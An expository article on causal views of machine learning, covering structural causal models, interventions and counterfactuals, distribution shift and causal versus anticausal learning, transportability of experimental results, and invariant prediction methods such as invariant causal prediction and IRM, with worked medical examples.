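# Causal Views of Machine Learning: Explaining Learning Problems, Generalising Beyond Training Data and Interpreting Models

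## What a causal model adds to a statistical one

Standard machine learning finds regularities in data and uses them to predict new cases. A causal model also describes how the data were generated. It treats each variable as the output of a mechanism, a process that turns the variable's direct causes into its value, and assumes that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same. While a statistical model describes a single distribution, a causal model therefore describes a family of them, made up of the distribution observed so far and one more for each change to the mechanisms.

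The geneticist Sewall Wright drew causes as arrows between variables in the 1920s, and in 1943 the economist Trygve Haavelmo represented an intervention by changing one equation in a system and keeping the rest. The computer scientist Judea Pearl in Los Angeles and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines at Carnegie Mellon University developed the modern theory of causal models around 1990. The two groups learned from each other. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, quote Pearl recalling that a slide in a 1991 lecture by Spirtes was the key to Pearl's own account of intervention.

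Bernhard Schölkopf, Dominik Janzing and Jonas Peters later applied this theory to machine learning, doing much of this work at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen. Kun Zhang has worked with both schools. *Learning causality and causality-related learning* (2017), which Zhang wrote with Schölkopf, Spirtes and Glymour, reviewed recent progress. Zhang and Spirtes now lead the causal AI team at Carnegie Mellon University. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, co-wrote the widely read manifesto *Towards Causal Representation Learning* with Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues.

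Causal knowledge is meant to explain why some learning problems are harder than others, to yield predictors that keep working outside the data they came from, and to turn statements about what happens inside a trained model into claims that an experiment could refute. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From statistical to causal learning*, argue for the first two aims, starting from what ordinary learning theory can and cannot guarantee.

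### Learning from one distribution

In supervised learning, an algorithm receives m pairs (x, y), such as photographs and their labels, and returns a function f that predicts y from x. The aim is to find an f with low risk, which is its average loss over the distribution P(x, y) that generates the pairs. For a classifier, the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. P is unknown, so the algorithm cannot compute the risk. The usual method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), instead picks the function with the lowest average loss on the training pairs.

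Statistical learning theory states when this substitution is safe. Suppose f comes from a class of functions with capacity h. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

risk(f) ≤ training error(f) + √( [ h · (log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ) ] / m ).

The capacity h is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that functions in the class can split into two groups in every possible way. It is three for straight lines in a plane. When m is large compared with h, the square-root term is small, and a low training error implies a low error on new cases.

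The proof needs the data to be independent draws from one distribution. If new cases come from a different distribution, the inequality still holds, but it bounds only the risk under the old one. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give the example of a vision system that recognises cows well but fails on a cow standing on a beach, because its training photographs seldom showed cows on beaches. Schölkopf and colleagues cite a detector of diabetic eye disease whose accuracy depended on socio-economic conditions in the Thai clinics that used it. A given network may still recognise cows on beaches, but its training error is no longer a reason to expect that it will.

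### Mechanisms, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) has one assignment for each variable,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ),

together with a distribution over the noise terms Uᵢ. PAᵢ stands for the variable's parents, its direct causes among the other variables in the model, and Uᵢ for everything else that affects it. The sign := marks a direction. One can rearrange an equation to put the cause on the left, but not an assignment. An arrow from each parent to its child gives the model's graph. Two assumptions usually come with it: the arrows form no loops, and the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out a hidden variable that affects two of the listed ones. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, points out that the real commitments lie in the arrows a modeller leaves out. An arrow merely permits an influence, whose strength the data may show to be small,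 whereas a missing arrow asserts that there is none.

Bareinboim and colleagues work through a medical case that shows what this machinery is for. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease (Z = 1). Doctors prescribe a drug (X = 1) mainly to patients with a certain symptom, which 95% of resistant patients show and nobody else does. As a result the drug reaches 86% of resistant patients and 10% of the others. Every resistant patient who takes it survives (Y = 1), and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of the resistant survive and 30% of the rest. (The original treats the symptom as a variable of its own; averaging over it leaves these three.) In symbols:

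Z := U_Z,  X := f_X(Z, U_X),  Y := f_Y(X, Z, U_Y),

with arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y.

Given the two assumptions, the joint distribution of any SCM splits into one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(xᵢ | paᵢ),  and here  P(z, x, y) = P(z) · P(x | z) · P(y | x, z).

Now suppose a health official gives everyone the drug. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the assignment for X with the constant 1. In the graph this erases the arrow from Z to X, since resistance no longer has any bearing on who gets treated. In the formula it deletes the factor P(x | z) and leaves the others alone:

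P(z, y | do(x)) = P(z) · P(y | x, z).

This is the truncated factorisation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines published it in 1993 as the "Manipulation Theorem", and Pearl finds it implicit in earlier work by the epidemiologist James Robins. In the general case, we likewise drop the factor of every variable that the intervention sets and put the set values into the remaining factors.

Summing over z shows how far doing differs from seeing:

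A statistical model gives P(y | x), the distribution of y among cases where x is observed. A causal model can also give P(y | do(x)), the distribution of y when x is set by intervention. If adjusting for z is enough to remove confounding, then P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(y | x, z), whereas P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z). The two can differ because the first weights each z by how common it is overall, and the second by how common it is among cases with that x.

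The only difference is how much weight each kind of patient gets. Among patients who took the drug, 74% are resistant, so 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't take it. The drug therefore looks very beneficial in the records. But only 25% of the whole population is resistant. If everyone took the drug, 25% would survive. If no one took it, 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%, would survive, so the drug lowers survival on average.

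Resistance is a confounder in this example, a common cause of treatment and survival. A correlation is spurious when it comes from a common cause and not from any effect of one variable on the other. A stock example is the correlation between stork numbers and human birth rates across Europe, where economic development may be a common cause. Pearl shows that a confounder can't be defined statistically as anything that correlates with both treatment and outcome, because a variable through which the treatment works also correlates with both but is not a confounder. Two datasets can therefore look identical and still require different adjustments.

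Correlations are still useful. An insurer that only wants to forecast which patients will survive can rely on the 74% as long as doctors keep prescribing in the same way.

### Why most changes should be local

Suppose a second hospital has the same patients and the same drug but assigns the drug by coin toss. ERM on the first hospital's records, with treatment as the only input, yields the rule "whoever took the drug will live". This rule is right for 70% of patients at the first hospital but only 42.5% at the second, which is worse than guessing. A rule that also uses resistance predicts survival for resistant patients and death for the others. It is right for 79% of patients at the first hospital and 85% at the second.

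In the causal factorisation, only P(x | z) differs between the hospitals. Writing the same joint distribution in a non-causal order, as P(y) · P(x | y) · P(z | x, y), makes every factor differ. For example, overall survival, P(y), drops from 44% to 32.5%. A learner that stores the causal factors therefore has to relearn only one factor instead of three.

Schölkopf and colleagues generalise this into the principle of independent causal mechanisms. A system's mechanisms are represented by the factors P(xᵢ | paᵢ), and the principle holds that changing one factor leaves the others unchanged and that knowing some of them gives no information about the rest. Their standard example is altitude and temperature at weather stations. Austria and Switzerland have different distributions of altitude, but altitude affects temperature through much the same physics in both, so P(temperature | altitude) should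 carry over from one country to the other, while P(altitude | temperature) should not.

Under the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, small changes in a distribution usually affect only a few causal factors. Moving between environments is then an intervention, whether or not anyone intended it. It is often a "soft" intervention, which changes a mechanism without fixing its output. What can still be learned depends largely on which factor has changed and whether the learner is predicting an effect from its cause or the reverse.

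The hypothesis that shifts are usually sparse does not follow from probability theory, and it has exceptions. A move to another country could change the patients, the prescribing and the strain of the disease all at once. Whether a shift is sparse also depends on the choice of variables. Dimming a lamp is one change to a scene, but it alters nearly every pixel in a photograph of it. We should therefore expect sparse shifts among well-chosen variables, and for images or text somebody has to find those variables first, which is the task of causal representation learning. Some researchers use sparsity as a clue to what the variables are. Zhang, in *Causal Principles Meet Deep Learning*, argues that because causal systems change in minimal and independent ways, one can recover their hidden variables from data.

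### Three rungs of questions

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three rungs, which he calls the ladder of causation. The drug example supplies one for each.

| Rung | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | How likely is a patient who took the drug to have survived? | 74% |
| Intervention (doing) | How many patients would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | Of those who went without and died, how many would have lived had they taken it? | 2% |

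The classification is still in use. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) puts supervised learning on the first rung and multi-armed bandits, which learn by trying actions, on the second.

The third answer takes three steps. The first is to work out what the actual outcome reveals about the background conditions. Patients who went without the drug and died make up 48.3% of the population, and resistant patients in this group make up only 1.05% of the population. The second step is to set X = 1 in the model, as for any intervention. The third is to read off the result for these patients. The drug would have saved only the resistant ones, who are about 2% of the group (1.05 out of 48.3). The same method shows that about 89% of the patients who went without the drug and survived would have died on it. So the doctors were choosing their patients well, which the drug's average effect does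 not show.

Evidence from a lower rung does not in general settle a question on a higher one. Suppose records show no correlation between a treatment and survival, and a randomised trial finds that half the patients survive in either arm. The treatment may do nothing, or half of all patients may survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Bareinboim and colleagues show that these two models predict the same results for every observation and experiment. But for a patient who took the treatment and died, the first model implies that the patient would have died without it too, and the second that the patient would have lived. They also construct a model with the same uncorrelated records in which treating everybody would raise survival from a half to three quarters, so first-rung evidence from records does not in general settle second-rung questions about interventions either.

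Their Causal Hierarchy Theorem establishes that such cases are the norm. For almost every SCM (the exceptions have measure zero), there are others that match it on a lower rung but differ from it on a higher one. The theorem concerns data alone, but assumptions can make it possible to answer higher-rung questions from lower-rung data. The 25% in the table can be calculated from the first hospital's records without an experiment because the graph is known and the records include resistance. Pearl calls a quantity identifiable if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and fit the observed distribution also agree on that quantity. Without records of resistance, or of the symptom that stands in for it, the data on treatment and survival would fit a model in which the drug helps. Pearl's maxim is that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observational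 data cannot test, so more data of the same kind will not remove the need for it.

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen acknowledge that some critics also regard counterfactual statements as unscientific because they can't be tested. For example, nobody can treat a dead patient again to see whether a different treatment would have worked.

### Looking inside a trained network

That difficulty largely disappears with an artificial neural network. A researcher can run the network twice on the same input, altering one internal quantity the second time, and compare the results. The mechanisms are the network's computations, and anyone with access to the weights can record or overwrite each of them. Interpreting these computations is still hard, and interpretability researchers have a handful of tools for it.

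Activations are the numbers a network computes at an internal layer for a given input. A probe is a small model trained on the activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. Activation patching replaces some of the activations in one run with those from a run on another input and measures how the output changes. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to push the output towards some behaviour, such as refusing a request. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept.

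Probes belong to the first rung, association. An accurate probe shows that a network's activations correlate with a property, but that correlation may play no part in producing the output. Patching and steering intervene on the activations, so they can give evidence about what the activations do. The features found by a sparse autoencoder are candidate variables, and researchers need to intervene on them to test whether the network's behaviour depends on them.

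## How causal direction explains which learning problems are solvable

A hospital that buys a diagnostic model trained elsewhere usually has many records of its own patients' features, X, but few confirmed diagnoses, Y. The training data came from a distribution P(X, Y), while the hospital's patients come from another, P′(X, Y), and the hospital can observe only P′(X). To predict well, it needs P′(Y | X). Whether it can infer this depends on which mechanism differs between the two places and on whether X causes Y or Y causes X.

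### Four shifts and three graphs

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, distinguish shifts by the distribution that differs between environments:

- covariate shift: P(X) ≠ P′(X)
- label shift: P(Y) ≠ P′(Y)
- conditional shift: P(X | Y) ≠ P′(X | Y)
- concept shift: P(Y | X) ≠ P′(Y | X)

These shifts rarely occur alone, because a change to one factor of P(X) · P(Y | X) usually alters both factors of P(Y) · P(X | Y), and vice versa. (Many researchers reserve "covariate shift" for cases where P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not, and "label shift" for cases where P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not.) Reddy and colleagues add an unobserved variable U to the graph, with a distribution that differs between environments. Which conditional stays fixed depends on where U enters the graph.

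Let U be the local mix of industries, X exposure to asbestos and Y lung disease, with the graph U → X → Y. Industry affects the disease only through exposure, so P(y | x, u) = P(y | x), and

P′(y | x) = Σ_u P(y | x, u) · P′(u | x) = P(y | x) · Σ_u P′(u | x) = P(y | x).

A town with more shipyards has more exposure and more disease, but the risk at a given level of exposure is the same as elsewhere.

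For U → Y → X, the same steps with X and Y exchanged give P′(x | y) = P(x | y). For example, an epidemic (U) makes an illness (Y) more common without changing how often the illness causes a fever (X). The epidemic does change P(Y | X), the probability of illness given a fever, which a diagnostic model uses, because it depends on how common the illness is.

If U causes both X and Y, neither derivation holds. In the previous section's example, a quarter of patients had a natural resistance, and doctors gave the drug mainly to them. Suppose the records omit resistance (U), and in a second town half the patients are resistant while everything else is the same. Then the share of patients who take the drug rises from 29% to 48%, overall survival from 44% to 61%, the share of survivors who had taken the drug from 49% to 70%, and survival among those who took it from 74% to 90%. P(X, Y | U) is the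 same in both towns, but this is little help when U can't be observed.

Reddy and colleagues argue that such hidden confounding is common in real tabular data. They also simulate a case where it reverses a trend. Y rises with X inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data slopes downwards. Adding summary statistics of each environment's inputs restores the upward slope, because these statistics partly stand in for the hidden confounder U.

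Even under U → X → Y, a trained model can fail on new inputs. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues point out in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that training on finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were dense. If the new inputs lie elsewhere, that function may poorly approximate the true P(Y | X), which is itself unchanged.

### Correcting for a change in prevalence

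Schölkopf and colleagues call learning causal when a model predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal when it predicts a cause from its effect. Anticausal learning is very common. A writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7, so a program that reads handwritten digits infers the cause from the effect. A doctor who infers an illness from a symptom does the same.

Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with an illness and in 10% of healthy people, and that 10% of patients are ill. By Bayes' rule,

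P(ill | symptom) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

At another hospital half the patients are ill. The illness causes the symptom as often as before, so P(symptom | ill) is still 0.9, but now

P′(ill | symptom) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.

A model from the first hospital would treat these patients as a toss-up. The second hospital can repair it without retraining. Since P(x | y) is the same in both places, P′(y | x) is proportional to P(x | y) · P′(y), and therefore to

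P(y | x) · w(y),  where w(y) = P′(y) / P(y).

The weight is 0.5/0.1 = 5 for "ill" and 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for "healthy". Multiplying the old model's outputs, both 0.5, by these weights gives 2.5 and 0.28, and rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.9 and 0.1. The hospital can instead apply the same weights to the training examples and fit a new model.

The hospital doesn't need diagnoses to find the new prevalence π either. The symptom's overall frequency must equal 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so if half of all patients have the symptom, π is 0.5. This works only if different prevalences produce different symptom frequencies. Schölkopf and colleagues call a conditional distribution with this property injective. For variables with finitely many values, it means that the matrix of probabilities P(x | y) has full rank. A symptom equally common in the ill and the healthy would fail this condition, because its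 frequency would be the same at any prevalence.

In *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013), Kun Zhang and colleagues use "target shift" to mean a change in P(Y) with P(X | Y) fixed, as in the example. They also treat conditional shift, where P(Y) is fixed and P(X | Y) changes, and "generalized target shift", where both change. They correct for these shifts by reweighting or transforming the training examples, but when P(X | Y) changes, they have to restrict how it can change. For instance, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Transferable Components*, by Gong, Zhang and colleagues, assumes that Y causes X and looks for components of the features whose distribution given Y matches across domains after shifting and rescaling. That would suit two laboratories whose machines report the same quantity on different scales.

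Some such restriction is unavoidable. All that the second hospital observes in the example is that the symptom's frequency has gone from 18% to 50%. At least three stories fit that fact and the training data equally well:

| What has changed | Share of patients who are ill | Share ill among those with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| The illness has become more common | 50% | 90% |
| The feature has become more common in healthy people, perhaps because of a cold going round | 10% | 18% |
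| The feature is a cause of the illness, such as an exposure, and has become more common | 26% | 50% |

A hospital that makes the wrong causal assumption will get a precise but badly wrong figure, and it cannot detect the error from its unlabelled data. Zhang and colleagues use background knowledge about what causes what to choose between the cases.

### When unlabelled data help

Causal direction also matters when the data distribution has not shifted. Semi-supervised learning combines a small labelled set with a large unlabelled one from the same distribution, in the hope that a better estimate of P(X) will improve the estimate of P(Y | X). Schölkopf and colleagues argued in 2012 that this hope is reasonable in anticausal problems but not in causal ones.

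If X causes Y, the independence of mechanisms implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X). Extra inputs without labels therefore improve the estimate of P(X) but not the estimate of P(Y | X). For example, a thousand more records of the doses patients took will not help find the dose at which a drug becomes toxic if the records leave out the outcomes.

If Y → X, the two independent pieces are P(Y) and P(X | Y). Both of the quantities that matter to the learner combine these pieces:

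P(x) = Σ_y P(y) · P(x | y)  and  P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y) / P(x).

Knowing more about P(X) can therefore narrow down P(Y | X). For example, a blood marker might read around 10 in healthy people and around 20 in ill people. A large set of unlabelled readings would then show two clusters with a gap near 15, and a few labels would be enough to identify which cluster is which group. Researchers usually justify semi-supervised learning by assuming that points in one cluster share a label, or that the boundary between classes runs through a region with few points. Both assumptions link P(X) to P(Y | X), and independence rules out that link when X is the cause.

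Schölkopf and von Kügelgen note that we should expect P(Y | X) to stay the same when P(X) changes only in the causal direction, where X causes Y, but unlabelled data are useless there. In the anticausal direction, where Y causes X, P(X) carries information about P(Y | X), so unlabelled data can help, but a change in P(X) is also more likely to make the predictor fail. In *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), Schölkopf recalls that his group first expected classifiers to inherit the stability of causal mechanisms, then noticed that many classifiers were predicting causes from effects.

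The 2012 paper contains no new experiments. Its evidence comes from three published comparisons, whose data sets Schölkopf and colleagues sorted by causal direction.

| Published comparison | Causal data sets | Anticausal or confounded data sets |
|---|---|---|
| 11 semi-supervised methods on 8 benchmark sets, with 100 labels | No significant gain on the only one | Gains on most |
| Self-training added to 6 classifiers, on 26 sets | No significant gain on the 3 | Gains on several |
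| Semi-supervised regression on 31 sets | Little gain on the 9 (p = 0.65) | Lower error on all 7 (p = 0.016) |

The regression result is the most convincing. The researchers categorised the data sets before analysing the results, and 0.016 is the smallest p-value that a two-sided test of this kind can give with seven data sets. The evidence that unlabelled data don't help in causal problems is weaker. It rests on thirteen data sets across the three comparisons, and failing to find a gain in nine regression problems does not show that there was none. Schölkopf and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and acknowledge that their sorting was subjective. They counted a data set as anticausal if at least one feature was an effect of the target, and as causal if they thought that the dependence ran mainly from features to target.

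Later work has mostly supported these claims. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) analyses the question using information theory. In *Semi-Supervised Learning under General Causal Models* (2025), Moore, Shim and colleagues credit this line of work with a proof for one class of parametric models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports the same pattern in language tasks, based on an experiment on deciphering text and a survey of published results. Language is a harder test than the small numerical data sets used in 2012, because the inputs and outputs are far more complex and may share many hidden causes.

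The prediction has several known exceptions. One concerns features of mixed type. If some features X_C cause the target and others X_E are its effects, so that X_C → Y → X_E, then

P(x_E | x_C) = Σ_y P(y | x_C) · P(x_E | y).

The left-hand side can be estimated without labels, and it constrains both terms on the right. *An Information-theoretical Approach to Semi-supervised Learning under Covariate-shift* (2022) uses this graph to generate test data because unlabelled examples are useful in it. Moore and colleagues extend the idea to features that are neither causes nor effects of the target but share an effect with it. They sort the possible graphs into five cases by which kinds of feature are present. The 2012 argument rules out a benefit from unlabelled data only in the case where all the features are causes. Their method uses labelled and unlabelled data to fit a generative model along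 the arrows of the graph, then produces synthetic labelled examples to train a classifier. It beat every method they compared it with on simulated and real data.

Unlabelled inputs can also help in a causal problem if the model will be tested on those same inputs. They show where a limited model needs to be accurate, even though they add no information about P(Y | X). Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected the benchmark results in the first row of the table.

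In a causal problem, extra unlabelled inputs can harm a Bayesian learner whose prior wrongly links the distribution of the cause to the mechanism, because each new input changes its beliefs about the mechanism. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) averages 10,000 simulations in which the true parameters were random. With a correlated prior, more unlabelled inputs made the learner slower to find the true mechanism, and ten unlabelled cases per labelled one did more harm than one unlabelled case per ten labelled ones.

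### Carrying an experiment to another population

Suppose researchers in Los Angeles run a randomised trial of a treatment X and measure its effect on an outcome Y. They also want to know the effect in New York, where they have only observational data. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, call the effect transportable if the trial, the observational data from both cities and the assumptions in a graph together determine the effect in New York.

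They write the assumptions down in a selection diagram, an ordinary causal graph with extra nodes labelled S. Each S node points at a variable whose mechanism may differ between the two populations. Leaving out an S node is a strong claim, because it means the mechanism is the same in both. Gong's *Bridging Causality and Learning* uses a similar device for prediction. It adds variables, θ, that point at each mechanism that may vary, and the learner adapts by estimating their values in the new domain.

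Let Z be age. Age affects who seeks treatment and how well people respond to it, and New Yorkers are older. The graph has arrows Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, plus S → Z for the difference in age. Write P* for distributions in New York, which correspond to S = s*. Then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) · P(z | do(x), s*)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P(z | do(x), s*)
= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

The first line splits the population by age. The second drops s* from the first factor, because S can affect Y only through age once the trial has set x, and age is already given. The third uses the fact that a treatment doesn't change anyone's age. The result combines age-specific effects from the Los Angeles trial with New York's age distribution. If 80% of younger and 40% of older patients recover with treatment, and younger patients make up 70% of the Los Angeles population and 40% of New York's,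 the recovery rate should be 68% in Los Angeles and 56% in New York.

An S node pointing at the treatment, X, would have made no difference. New Yorkers may be more inclined to take it, but the trial assigned it at random, so people's own choices do not affect the result.

The same calculation can give the wrong answer if Z is a different variable. Suppose Z is language skill, which affects neither treatment nor outcome and only reflects a person's unrecorded age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life and the two cities have the same age distribution, the unadjusted 68% is correct, and reweighting by skill would wrongly give 56%. If the cities' age distributions differ, reweighting may be necessary.

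A third formula applies when the treatment affects Z, as a drug might prevent heart disease by changing cholesterol levels. If the cities differ only in how cholesterol responds to the drug, and nothing confounds the relationship between the drug and cholesterol, the weights are P*(z | x), the frequency of each cholesterol level among New Yorkers who take the drug.

Sometimes no formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, give the smallest example. X affects Y, a hidden U affects both, and an S node points at Y. All variables are 0 or 1, U is 1 for half the people, and people left to themselves choose X = U. S is 0 in the trial city and 1 in the target city. Now compare two models, where ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ:

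Model 1: Y := (X ⊕ U) ⊕ S
Model 2: Y := 1 if S = 1, otherwise X ⊕ U

In the trial city, the two models are identical. Observers there see Y = 0 for everybody, because X always equals U, and a trial finds Y = 1 for half of each arm. In the target city, people who choose X for themselves all have Y = 1 under either model. Both models therefore fit every available observation and experiment, and more data of the same kinds could not distinguish them. But if the target city gave everyone X = 1, half the population would have Y = 1 under Model 1 and the whole population would under Model 2.

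Bareinboim and Pearl also provide an algorithm that takes any selection diagram and either returns a transport formula or finds the structure that makes one impossible. The algorithm is complete, meaning that it finds a formula whenever one exists. However, it assumes nothing about the shape of the functions, so some cases it classifies as impossible become solvable if one assumes, for example, that effects add up. Schölkopf and colleagues make the related criticism that the diagrams express invariance only through conditional independence. Two populations might share the function that links cause to effect and differ only in the noise, and an S node does not distinguish that case from a complete change of mechanism.

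### Where the graph comes from

All the work above requires a causal graph. Moore and colleagues assume that they know the graph. Pearl and Bareinboim also need to judge which mechanisms differ between populations, which they admit is more demanding than drawing a graph for one population.

How people collected the data is often the best guide to its causal direction. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) calls a task causal if the inputs came first and somebody then produced the labels from them, for example by annotation. Direction is therefore a property of a data set and may differ between data sets that look alike. In a set of handwritten digits, the label is a cause of the image if it records the digit the writer intended, but an effect if it records what someone else read. Translation has the same ambiguity, since either language may be the original. *Causal Direction of Data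 Collection Matters* (2021) recommends that researchers record the direction when they build a language data set, and suggests marking each translation example with its direction so that a model can treat the two directions differently.

Data can sometimes reveal the causal direction, given further assumptions. With only two correlated variables, there is no conditional independence to test, and without restrictions on the mechanism some model will fit in each direction. Schölkopf and colleagues assume additive noise, E = φ(C) + N, where the noise N is independent of the cause C. Except in cases such as a linear φ with Gaussian noise, this model fits a joint distribution in at most one direction. The test is to regress each variable on the other and check in which direction the residual is independent of the input. If the residual depends on the input in both directions, the assumption has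 failed, perhaps because of a confounder, and the method gives no answer.

A few labels from the new environment provide a more direct check. Of ten patients at the second hospital who have the symptom, about nine should be ill if the illness has become more common, and about two if the symptom has spread among the healthy. Labels would not fix the New York calculation, because a graph where Z is age and one where Z is language skill can produce the same distribution over everything measured in the two cities. Telling the two graphs apart would require recording people's ages.

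## Learning predictors that stay valid across environments

The corrections in the previous section all start from a causal graph. Without a graph, a learner with labelled data from several environments can look for a relationship between features and target that is the same in all of them, and use it to predict the target in a new environment.

Let X₁ be a cause of the target Y, and X₂ one of its effects:

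X₁ ~ N(0, 1),  Y := X₁ + ε,  X₂ := Y + η,

where ε has variance 1 and η has variance s². X₁ might be exposure to a toxin, Y the severity of an illness and X₂ a laboratory reading, with s² depending on how imprecise a hospital's machine is. At a hospital where s² = 0.25, the predictor with the lowest mean squared error is 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂. It misses Y by 0.2ε − 0.8η, so its error is

0.04 + 0.64s²,

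which is 0.2 at this hospital. The causal predictor, X₁ alone, misses by ε and has an error of 1 everywhere. At a hospital where s² = 4, the first predictor's error rises to 2.6. But the causal predictor wins only where s² exceeds 1.5.

### Why the worst case favours causes

If the features include all the direct causes of Y, and environments differ only through interventions on the features, then the causal predictor, E[Y | direct causes], has the smallest worst-case error of any predictor. In the example, a hospital might have a broken machine that prints random numbers. X₂ is useless there, so no predictor can have an error below 1. The causal predictor has an error of exactly 1 at every hospital, including this one, so no predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

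The same argument applies to any environment, because each has a possible twin with the same causes and outcomes in which the other features are pure noise. The causal predictor does equally well in both, and no other predictor does better in the twin. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove the result for any set of features such that the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every environment. The direct causes form such a set if nobody intervenes on Y and there is no hidden confounder.

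Hidden confounders can make even a true cause an unreliable predictor. Suppose an unrecorded variable H with variance 1 affects both X₁ and Y, so that X₁ := H + ν and Y := X₁ + H + ε. The slope in a regression of Y on X₁ is 1 + 1/(1 + Var ν), which is 1.5 when ν has variance 1 and 1.25 when it has variance 3. The best prediction rule changes with how X₁ is generated, although the mechanism for Y stays the same. Magliacane (2026), in the lecture *Causality-inspired ML/RL*, concludes that finding the causal parents is neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer. Transfer depends on whether Y is independent of the environment given the chosen features.

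That condition can be tested in the training environments but not in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call it a strong assumption that the condition also holds in new data, and doubt that anyone can prove anything useful about unseen environments without a similar assumption.

The minimax result also covers arbitrarily strong interventions, which may be more protection than necessary. If no hospital has s² above 4, the predictor 0.8·X₁ + 0.2·X₂ has an error of at most 0.8, so it beats the causal predictor throughout that range. On average, either approach can do better. Since the first predictor's error is linear in s², it beats the causal predictor on average whenever the average s² is below 1.5. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a case where X₂ := γY + noise and γ varies between environments. If γ averages zero, using only the causes beats pooling the data both on average and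 in the worst case. If γ has some other average, using only the causes does better once γ varies enough.

### Testing every set of features

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) introduced invariant causal prediction, which uses stability to find causes. The user supplies a list of candidate features and data divided into environments. The algorithm regresses Y on each subset of the features and tests, at significance level α, whether the coefficients and the size of the residuals are the same in every environment. It returns the features that appear in every subset that passes.

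Suppose X₁ has variance 1 at hospital A and 2 at hospital B, and s² is 0.25 at A and 1 at B. With plenty of data, the four tests give the following results.

| Features used | Hospital A | Hospital B | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Residual variance 2 | Residual variance 3 | No |
| X₁ | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Slope 1, residual variance 1 | Yes |
| X₂ | Slope 0.89, residual variance 0.22 | Slope 0.75, residual variance 0.75 | No |
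| X₁ and X₂ | Weights 0.2 and 0.8, residual variance 0.2 | Weights 0.5 and 0.5, residual variance 0.5 | No |

Only {X₁} passes, so the algorithm returns X₁. If S* is the set of true causes and Ŝ the answer, the guarantee is

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α.

The test rejects S* with probability at most α, and whenever it accepts S*, the intersection of the accepted sets contains only variables in S*. This guarantee holds even if the algorithm runs thousands of other tests. The algorithm also produces confidence intervals for the causal coefficients, which hold with probability at least 1 − 2α.

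The guarantee rules out false causes, but the method can still miss true ones. If the two hospitals differed only in s², Y would have the same distribution at both. The empty set would then pass along with {X₁}, so their intersection would be empty. The answer is also empty, with high probability, when there is only one environment. Because the method is this conservative, it is better suited to scientific discovery than to prediction.

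The user does not need to know which interventions created the environments. Peters and colleagues give an example from gene-knockout experiments, where one gene's activity varied more in the knockout data than in the observational data. The difference was no longer significant given the activity of a second gene, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first one's activity. The user can also create environments by splitting one dataset, provided that the splitting variable isn't an effect of Y, because splitting by an effect can destroy the invariance being tested.

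Interventions on Y itself break the method, and hidden confounders can too. Computation also limits how many features it can handle, because each additional feature doubles the number of subsets, and 30 features have more than a billion. The features must also be meaningful quantities, which pixels are not.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, set out to learn the stable features instead of selecting them from a list. Their method, IRM, takes labelled data divided into environments and trains a representation Φ, such as a neural network, with a classifier w on top. The same w must be the best possible classifier for Φ in every environment:

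minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every e,

where Rₑ is the risk in environment e. Each constraint is an optimisation problem of its own, which makes this version impractical. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself, fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ( d/dw Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1 )² ].

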